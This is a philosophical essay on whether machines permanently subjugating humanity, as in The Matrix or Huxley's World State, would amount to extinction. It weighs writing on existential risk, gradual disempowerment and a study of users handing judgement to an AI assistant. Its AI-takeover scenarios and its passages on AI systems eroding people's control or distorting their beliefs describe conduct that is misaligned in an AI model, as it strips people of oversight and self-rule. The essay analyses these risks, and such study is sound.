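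If we are minds, our survival depends on what a mind needs in order to last. Many philosophers think it needs some continuity of memory. Sauchelli points out that, on such a view, interrupting everyone's memories at once would threaten our existence even if nobody's heart stopped. Each of Pryor's resets might then end billions of people, and new people would begin in the same pods. Cypher asks the machines to make him forget everything, so he would not survive to enjoy the wealth for which he betrayed his friends.

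But ordinary captivity does not alter a person's memories. A captive who remembers her school, her wedding and what she planned to do on Friday is the same person she was last week.

Sauchelli mentions other versions of the psychological approach, which also require a person's mental states to be unified in a certain way, for example as the states of a single will or a single moral agent. On one of these views, a machine that replaced a woman's values every morning might end her existence even if she remembered everything. This view comes closer than any other theory he discusses to making freedom essential to us, but the freedom involved is something like autonomy, which the machines in the film mostly leave intact. The view is also of little help with people conditioned from birth, who never had an earlier self to lose.

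Moving from each of us to humanity raises a further problem. Sauchelli treats "we" as simply the sum of you, me and everyone else, but humanity has lasted even though nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive now. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which continues only if new trees replace the ones that die. On her comparison, a reset that ended everyone and started new people in their place would be like felling every tree and replanting at once. Knowing what each of us is would not tell us whether humanity had survived the reset.

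Sauchelli gives one useful test for whether humanity survives in its descendants. Suppose environmental damage turned our descendants into a new species, but they could still appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. He suspects that many writers on existential risk would say we had not gone extinct. The captives in *The Matrix* pass this test easily. Huxley's Alphas might pass it if the State gave them access to a good library, but his Epsilons would not.

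Sauchelli also considers whether an AI might count as one of us. If being one of us depends on having the right sort of mind, and a computer can have one, then machines could dominate every member of *Homo sapiens* without threatening the existence of all of "us". The conflict between Agent Smith and Neo in *The Matrix* would be a conflict within humanity, in which some of us had enslaved the rest, as has happened many times before. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness we have.

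He also notes that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the phrase "not surviving" to cover extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy. This is close to the extinction argument's conclusion, but it follows from a definition. One could just as easily define "not surviving" to include losing one's job, but unemployed people would still be alive.

### Losing an ability and losing the chance to use it

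A violinist in a cell without a violin can still play, in the sense that she knows how. If a stroke destroyed that skill, she could not play even with a violin in her hands. The extinction argument looks very different depending on whether machines would destroy our abilities or only prevent us from using them.

The captives in *The Matrix* have nearly everything on Frick's list. They write songs, revise theories in physics, and argue about whether to forgive their fathers. They also meet Finneron-Burns's definition, because they have human bodies, reason and culture, and flourish about as much as people did in 1999.

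Pellecchia (2025), in *The Future of AI*, says that the human can go extinct while the species lives, but his argument gives us little reason to think that this has happened to the captives in the film. He argues that AI threatens the human being as a maker of symbols who knows that he will die. He discusses Jang Ji-sung, whose daughter Nayeon died in 2017, and who met a simulation of her through a virtual reality headset two years later. He thinks that such replicas take away the tragedy of death, and that living with this tragedy is part of what makes us human. But the captives still live with this tragedy, because they really die and their friends really mourn them.

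People dominated by machines would still have the capacity for freedom. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that this capacity makes humans the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do. Jonas thought the moral universe would disappear if we did. But a captive who keeps a difficult promise is taking responsibility, so in Jonas's sense the moral universe would still exist under machine domination.

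This shows that "freedom" is ambiguous in the extinction argument. If it means an ability, then freedom is plausibly part of what makes humanity what it is. The film's captives have lost their freedom if the word means being in a position to use that ability on their largest problem, the machines. The argument needs "freedom" to mean the same thing in both claims. Making the captivity permanent doesn't solve this, because an ability that nobody ever gets to use is still an ability, just as a lump of sugar that never gets wet is still soluble.

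A defender might answer that human abilities, unlike the solubility of sugar, decay without practice. If somebody locked a village's lifeboat away for sixty years, the old crew would die and nobody would learn to handle the boat. Many skills can be lost this way, which is a good reason to worry about people who leave every decision to machines. But the captives in the film get plenty of practice by electing mayors, sitting on juries and running trade unions. Some escape and join a city that governs itself.

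Conditioned people may really have lost the ability to question their desires. Imagining a child's rescue is one way to test this. If rebels took a baby from a pod in *The Matrix* and raised her in Zion, she would presumably become an ordinary citizen. If they took an Epsilon from Huxley's hatchery, she might never learn to question what the State had taught her to want, because the hatchery had damaged her brain by starving her of oxygen as an embryo. But if she had a daughter who grew in a womb, the daughter would probably not have that damage.

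In a world populated only by Epsilons, no living person could examine their own aims, although a healthy child could learn to. "Extinct" seems too strong a word for humanity in that world. The Judean date palm disappeared centuries ago, but in 2005 scientists planted a seed about two thousand years old from Masada, and it grew. Humanity would be a little like that seed, because it could return, but only with somebody's help.

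Machines might breed people for a thousand generations, until no child could question her aims however rescuers raised her, and none of her descendants could either. It would then seem right to say that something had ceased to exist. But these people would be about as close to us as cattle are to the aurochs, whether or not biologists classified them as a new species. The claim that humanity has literally ended is therefore most convincing when the outcome is nearly an ordinary extinction, because the machines have replaced us with a different kind of animal.

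### Enslaved people and people with severe disabilities

The most serious moral objection to the argument is that it denies the humanity of enslaved people. If being human requires the ability to reason about one's aims, the argument also seems to exclude people with disabilities so severe that they have never been able to speak or weigh one reason against another. Slave owners and eugenicists used similar claims to justify terrible acts.

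One reply is that humanity as a whole survives as long as some people are free, but this works badly when applied to slavery. Suppose machines have enslaved everyone except the inhabitants of one island, and then the islanders die of influenza. Nothing has happened to the slaves, but on this account humanity has just ended. The reply also implies that until then the islanders had been keeping humanity going on the slaves' behalf, which is insulting to the slaves.

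A much better view is that slaves never lost the freedom that matters, because they kept the ability to shape their own future. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolt in 1791, and its leaders declared Haiti independent in 1804. The rebels already had this ability before the revolt, but their owners had been using force to stop them from exercising it.

This does not help the woman who has never had the ability. The appeal to humanity as a whole is more useful here. A lifeboat crew must be able to launch the boat, but a member who is too ill to row still belongs to the crew. Similarly, humanity as a whole might need the ability to reason about its aims, although no single person needs it to belong. The woman belongs because she is somebody's daughter and was born among us.

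But if everyone were like her, as in *The Stupid Virus*, a defender of the argument would have to say that humanity had ended. The defender should add that the victims would still have every right not to suffer that they had before, since they could still feel pain and miss each other. So the defender cannot treat "humanity", in this sense, as the source of anybody's rights. Otherwise the machines could use the argument to claim that there was no longer anyone in the pods to wrong.

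The best reply to the objection is therefore that the freedom that matters is an ability, which oppression alone does not take away, and that it belongs to humanity as a whole, so nobody is excluded for lacking it. But this reply also applies to the captives in *The Matrix*, which undermines the extinction argument. If slaves keep their humanity because they keep the ability to govern their lives, so do people in pods. To say that humanity is extinct in the film, a defender would have to deny the humanity of all the captives, as slave owners denied the humanity of the people they enslaved.

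### Is humanity like a state?

She could still try to base the literal claim on independence from a master, or on collective self-rule. These are positions people occupy in relation to others, not abilities they have in themselves, and some things do stop existing when they lose a position of this kind. The Polish state, for example, literally ceased to exist in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up what remained of Poland, although millions of Poles were still alive and speaking Polish.

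Machines could not end humanity by conquest, as they could a state, because humanity has never had a government of its own to abolish. It has sometimes acted together, as when every country ratified the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, but nobody thinks that humanity came into existence when people first cooperated on that scale.

Humanity seems more like the Polish nation, which outlasted its state. In 1797 Józef Wybicki wrote a song, now Poland's national anthem, for Polish soldiers serving in Italy. It begins, "Poland has not yet perished, as long as we are alive." Poland had no state of its own at the time and did not become independent again until 1918.

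## Permanent subjugation compared with extinction

The evaluative reading of the extinction argument is that captivity might be as bad as extinction even if humanity lived on, as the Polish nation lived on without a state. Writers on existential risk have made similar claims for over twenty years, counting some futures full of living people among the worst that could happen.

### Life sentences

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Existential risks threaten everyone with the worst kind of harm, which he calls "terminal", meaning that the victims die or permanently lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples include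 death, severe brain damage or a life sentence in prison for one person, and genocide or permanent enslavement for a group.

If machines enslaved all of humanity forever, that would count as an existential catastrophe. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, according to Bostrom, because humanity could eventually recover, though many of the victims could not.

Bostrom's kinds of existential disaster include the "shriek", in which an advanced civilisation emerges in a narrow and undesirable form, and the "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation slowly loses nearly everything we value. Moore (2016) gives the example of a shriek in which a supercomputer rules over miserable humans forever.

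Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, says that permanent failures short of extinction are "of comparable seriousness" to it because of how much value both would destroy. He measures that value mainly in future lives. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people would live in total. He estimates that if their descendants spread through space, there could be at least 10³⁴ years of human life, far more than would be possible on Earth.

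This explains how lasting captivity could be nearly as bad as extinction, but it gives little support to an argument about freedom. If machines kept a billion cheerful captives on Earth for as long as it stayed habitable, humanity would lose almost all of the future it could have had by expanding into space. A free and happy humanity that never left Earth would lose the same thing, so the loss doesn't depend on whether people are free. If that free humanity also stopped short of the most advanced technology, Bostrom would class its future as "permanent stagnation", another kind of existential catastrophe.

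Bostrom also defines "humanity" as intelligent life that comes from Earth, because he sees no reason to think that the biological species is what we value. This definition includes the machines in *The Matrix*, as would one based on reason alone. If their civilisation developed well enough, it is not clear that an existential catastrophe would have happened.

His rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is useful for choosing between preventing a catastrophe and doing almost anything else, but not for choosing between two catastrophes, since it treats painless extinction, comfortable captivity and endless torture as equal failures.

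*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom gives genocide too little weight. People who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, and the chapter argues that this fits his own definition of an existential risk. Bostrom could reply that humanity as a whole has kept most of its potential after every genocide so far. But looking only at humanity's total potential can hide the subjugation of most people. If machines enslaved every country except one, and that country went on to settle the galaxy, the total might hardly fall.

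### Dystopias and dark ages

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One form is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but gets stuck in a terrible state. Ord classifies these dystopias by whether their inhabitants want them. A small group might force the dystopia on everyone else, much as the machines do in *The Matrix*. Most people might want it, as in Huxley's World State. It might also persist because people can't coordinate to change it, even though nobody wants it.

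This improves on a single category for bad futures, because each kind of dystopia would need something different to last. A tyrant has to prevent revolts, while Huxley's Controllers mainly have to keep each generation as contented as the last.

For Ord, a dystopia that ends is still unrecoverable if it leaves humanity much more likely to die out or collapse than to flourish. If humanity's chances are as good as ever, the dystopia was only a dark age. That is a sensible way to judge humanity's history as a whole, but it largely leaves out the people who lived through the dark age. If forty generations lived and died in pods over a thousand years, and the forty-first got out and prospered, there would have been no existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

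Writers in this field now commonly class lasting tyranny alongside extinction. *Existential risk*, an entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples of such a risk.

### Does humanity survive in the Matrix?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish two outcomes that the word "totalitarianism" covers. In a *loss of autonomy*, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a *loss of control*, AI systems rule humanity politically but may leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives. They say humanity can survive a loss of control alone, but not a loss of autonomy.

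This distinction is helpful, but it goes against the extinction argument in the case that inspired it, *The Matrix*. People there choose their own jobs and friends, while the machines hold political power. That sounds like a loss of control, so humanity would have survived. One could answer that the definition of lost autonomy includes having no control over one's destiny, and the captives have none. But the definition doesn't settle whether people have lost autonomy if they can make meaningful choices in their own lives but have no power over the future of their species. People in Huxley's lower castes fit the definition better, since they have lost both the choices and the power.

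Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use their definition to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. If that probability is 10 per cent, some of the futures it covers may still contain billions of people, and a reader cannot tell from the single figure how many of the futures do. Someone who hears the figure will probably imagine that none of them contain people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that readers may prefer other terms, and say that the choice makes no real difference to their arguments.

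*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this problem by treating extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints that each need their own evidence. People are permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and rich.

The separation matters when somebody adds up the risks. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a global catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance that such a catastrophe would lead to one of the three endpoints. The chance of reaching an endpoint through catastrophe is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that people lose their influence for good without any catastrophe, the total is 7 per cent, and a researcher who studied only catastrophes would miss most of it.

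However, the analysis doesn't identify which endpoint would be worst or specify how influence must be spread among people. If one family commanded the machines and everyone else obeyed, humans would still steer civilisation, but nearly all of them would be as powerless as the captives in the film.

### Losing control without a captor

People could permanently lose control of their civilisation without a war, a prison or an illusion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen through a long series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. It would be what Bostrom calls a "whimper", an existential catastrophe in which what people value is lost gradually and irreversibly.

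Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think a more important reason is that these systems have always needed people in order to function, and they argue that AI could remove that need.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because other people benefit from growing, shipping and brewing it, and because she earns money from her own work. Suppose a coffee company lets an AI system choose its suppliers and set its prices, and does better as a result. Its rivals must do the same or lose customers. Students see that jobs in purchasing and planning have no future and train for something else, which leaves fewer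 people who could do the work and gives companies another reason to automate it.

If this happened in nearly every industry, wages would disappear, and companies would produce less for people and more for whoever had money. In the milder version, people would live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, while most of the economy served purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy. Entertainment might be almost free while food became too expensive to buy.

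Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, who forbade sex, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful belief could spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a faint early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and it later proved easy to prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

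States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let about seventy thousand demonstrators march past them, which automated police might not have done. Kulveit and colleagues also point to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. A state that lived on the profits of AI could be in the same position. It might still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

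The three changes would reinforce one another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone a basic income, it would solve the problem of wages. But citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

Nobody sets out to deceive the people in this story or rewrites their desires, although machine-made culture may influence them a great deal. It is doubtful whether they have a master. They are more like the fishing village that depends on a world price it cannot control, and they have most clearly lost a common say over the future. Under Krook's guardian AI, they would at least have somebody to petition. Because nobody is holding them captive, they also have no Zion to escape to.

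### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice what was going on and stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But the tobacco companies lost much of that fight. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and only around one in nine does now. The example shows that money can delay a correction for a long time, but not that it can prevent one. However, the doctors, voters and jurors who corrected the tobacco companies all still had some power to use.

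The comparison with oil states is also less worrying than it looks. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do no paid work but still have a lot of influence over governments because they vote. These cases suggest that people can keep political power after they stop being economically useful. They don't show that people could keep it if machines also replaced soldiers, officials and judges, because people still do those jobs in Norway.

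*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues do need something like this assumption, because if progress stopped while companies and armies still needed people for a tenth of their work, they would have a reason to keep many people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

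It is also uncertain whether disempowerment would stop short of extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think it plausible that disempowerment would end in extinction. Disempowerment would then be a stage on the way to extinction, and the question of which is worse would not arise.

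### What people already hand over

Evidence from the last two years bears on only the first steps of this story, and some of it concerns lost skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures performed without the system, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent in the three months before it arrived to 22 per cent in the three months after. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

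Losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values, or to act on them. A doctor who gets worse at colonoscopies has not lost control of her life. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who use GPS may forget how to steer by the stars but still get where they want to go.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of that more serious loss in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The larger model checked whether the assistant might distort the user's beliefs about reality, whether the user was handing over moral judgements, and whether the user was handing over decisions or actions that depended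 on their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). But Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those in which people asked for help with software.

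Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. A few came back to say they had regretted it immediately and that "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent, and most of these users expressed no regret.

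Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year. However, people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of raters may have changed. For example, as assistants make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up more of the sample.

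Users rated conversations that could disempower them more favourably than average. This matters for gradual disempowerment because companies use people's ratings to train their assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that turn such preferences into a training signal and found that it neither rewarded nor penalised disempowering answers much. But companies have little commercial reason to stop people from handing over their judgement if people like doing so.

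The study has other limits. It covers one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company. The other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers saw single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did next and may have missed much of the harm. They report that the AI's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

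Sharma and colleagues mention an extreme possibility, in which people's judgements and actions are so far from their own values that they become "substrates" through which AI lives. They cite another writer who calls this "the death of our humanity". This is very close to the extinction argument, though it concerns autonomy more than independence from a master. The study found about one regretted message in every 5,500 conversations, which is far from that extreme. It does show that some people will give up their own judgement without any pressure, and often like the result.

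### A fourth outcome for Parfit

Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit says most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

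We can add a fourth outcome, in which machines take over without killing anyone and keep humans captive for as long as the Earth is habitable. How bad this is compared with the other three depends on why extinction is bad.

Émile Torres distinguishes two kinds of view about why extinction would be bad. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. A war that kills everyone is terrible because of the pain and the deaths, but if everybody freely decided not to have children, nothing further would be wrong with the result. On a *further-loss view*, extinction is also bad because of what would no longer exist or never come to exist. Parfit's remark about the two wars expresses a further-loss view, but people who hold such views disagree about what is lost.

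Suppose that what matters is the happiness of future people, and that we simply add up everyone's welfare. Bostrom's lower figure is 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. If a captive's life is 80 per cent as good as a free one, extinction would lose all of the future's welfare and permanent captivity would lose a fifth of it. If the survivors rebuilt, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would end about eight billion lives, less than a millionth of the future total. From best to worst, the order is peace, the war with survivors, captivity and extinction. If the captives' lives were so miserable that never being born would be better, captivity would come last.

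On this view, a bloodless takeover that makes every later life a fifth worse is about 250,000 times as bad as a war that kills eight billion people. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. It also has little to do with freedom, because a permanent decline in everybody's sleep quality could lead to the same result.

Someone who cares most about achievement would mind extinction because it ends science, art and moral progress. She would probably rank the outcomes in the same order, but where she placed captivity would depend on what the captives could do. Olivier Messiaen wrote his *Quartet for the End of Time* in a German prisoner-of-war camp, and he and three other musicians performed it there in January 1941. She would think unhappy captives who produced such music much better than no people at all, whereas someone who judged by total welfare might rank their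 captivity below extinction. But if machines kept resetting the world, as Pryor supposes, she would consider captivity about as bad as extinction.

The order is very different on equivalence views. The two wars are almost equally bad, since the second kills only 1 per cent more of the population. A takeover that kills nobody is clearly better than either war for people alive now. But captivity would have new victims in every generation, while the war that kills everyone would have none after the last death. If each new victim has a complaint, captivity could eventually become the worst of the four outcomes.

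People can be wronged by captivity even if their lives are worth living and they would never have existed without it. Many people born into slavery would not have existed if slavery hadn't brought their parents together, and their owners still wronged them by keeping them as slaves. A captive born in a pod may have the same complaint. So an equivalence view gives the extinction argument some unexpected support. It allows captivity to be as bad as extinction, or worse, because of what happens to the captives, without appealing to the lost potential of the species.

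### A one in a thousand chance

All these rankings assume that captivity lasts as long as the Earth is habitable. If the captives instead had a 0.1 per cent chance of getting free each year, perhaps because the machines might break down or release them, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of being free within a thousand years and over 99 per cent within five thousand. Extinction offers no such chance of recovery. Bostrom notes that another intelligent species might evolve in our place, but he thinks this is very far from certain, and it would not bring us back.

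If captivity has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, it lasts a thousand years on average. With a billion captives at a time, each living a hundred years, that makes ten billion lives. If each life is a fifth worse, the loss is equivalent to two billion whole lives, compared with eight billion for the war. A larger captive population would raise the loss, but it would still be far smaller than the loss from permanent captivity. This small yearly chance of ending changes captivity from 250,000 times as bad as the war to a quarter as bad.

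These numbers are only illustrations, and the most doubtful assumption is that the yearly chance of escape stays the same. Machines might get better at preventing escapes. If the yearly chance halved every century, the captives would have only about an 18 per cent chance of ever getting free. Their captivity would probably last forever, even though the yearly chance of escape never reached zero.

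The captives might also die out before they are freed. Suppose that each year they have a 0.1 per cent chance of liberation and a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction, because the pods are fragile. Captivity would then be certain to end eventually, but with a three in four chance of ending in extinction. By Ord's standard this looks like an unrecoverable dystopia, even though the captives could be freed in any year.

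Liberation is worth less if the people freed can't run a society because their skills have died out, as the lifeboat crew's did, or don't want to because machines have conditioned them not to. To say that captives could recover, we need to know both whether they might be freed and what they would still be able to do.

A captive could never confirm that her captivity was permanent, since her descendants might still get free later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about collapsed civilisations. Failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and a claim of permanence needs evidence about why recovery would remain impossible.

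In *The Matrix*, whether humanity's subjugation is permanent depends on the machines keeping their power and their purposes. Gradual disempowerment involves no captors whose lapse could free people. If people still had money and votes, they might only need to agree to take back some of the work. If they had lost those too, they would have to rebuild farms, courts and armies that could compete with the ones machines already ran.
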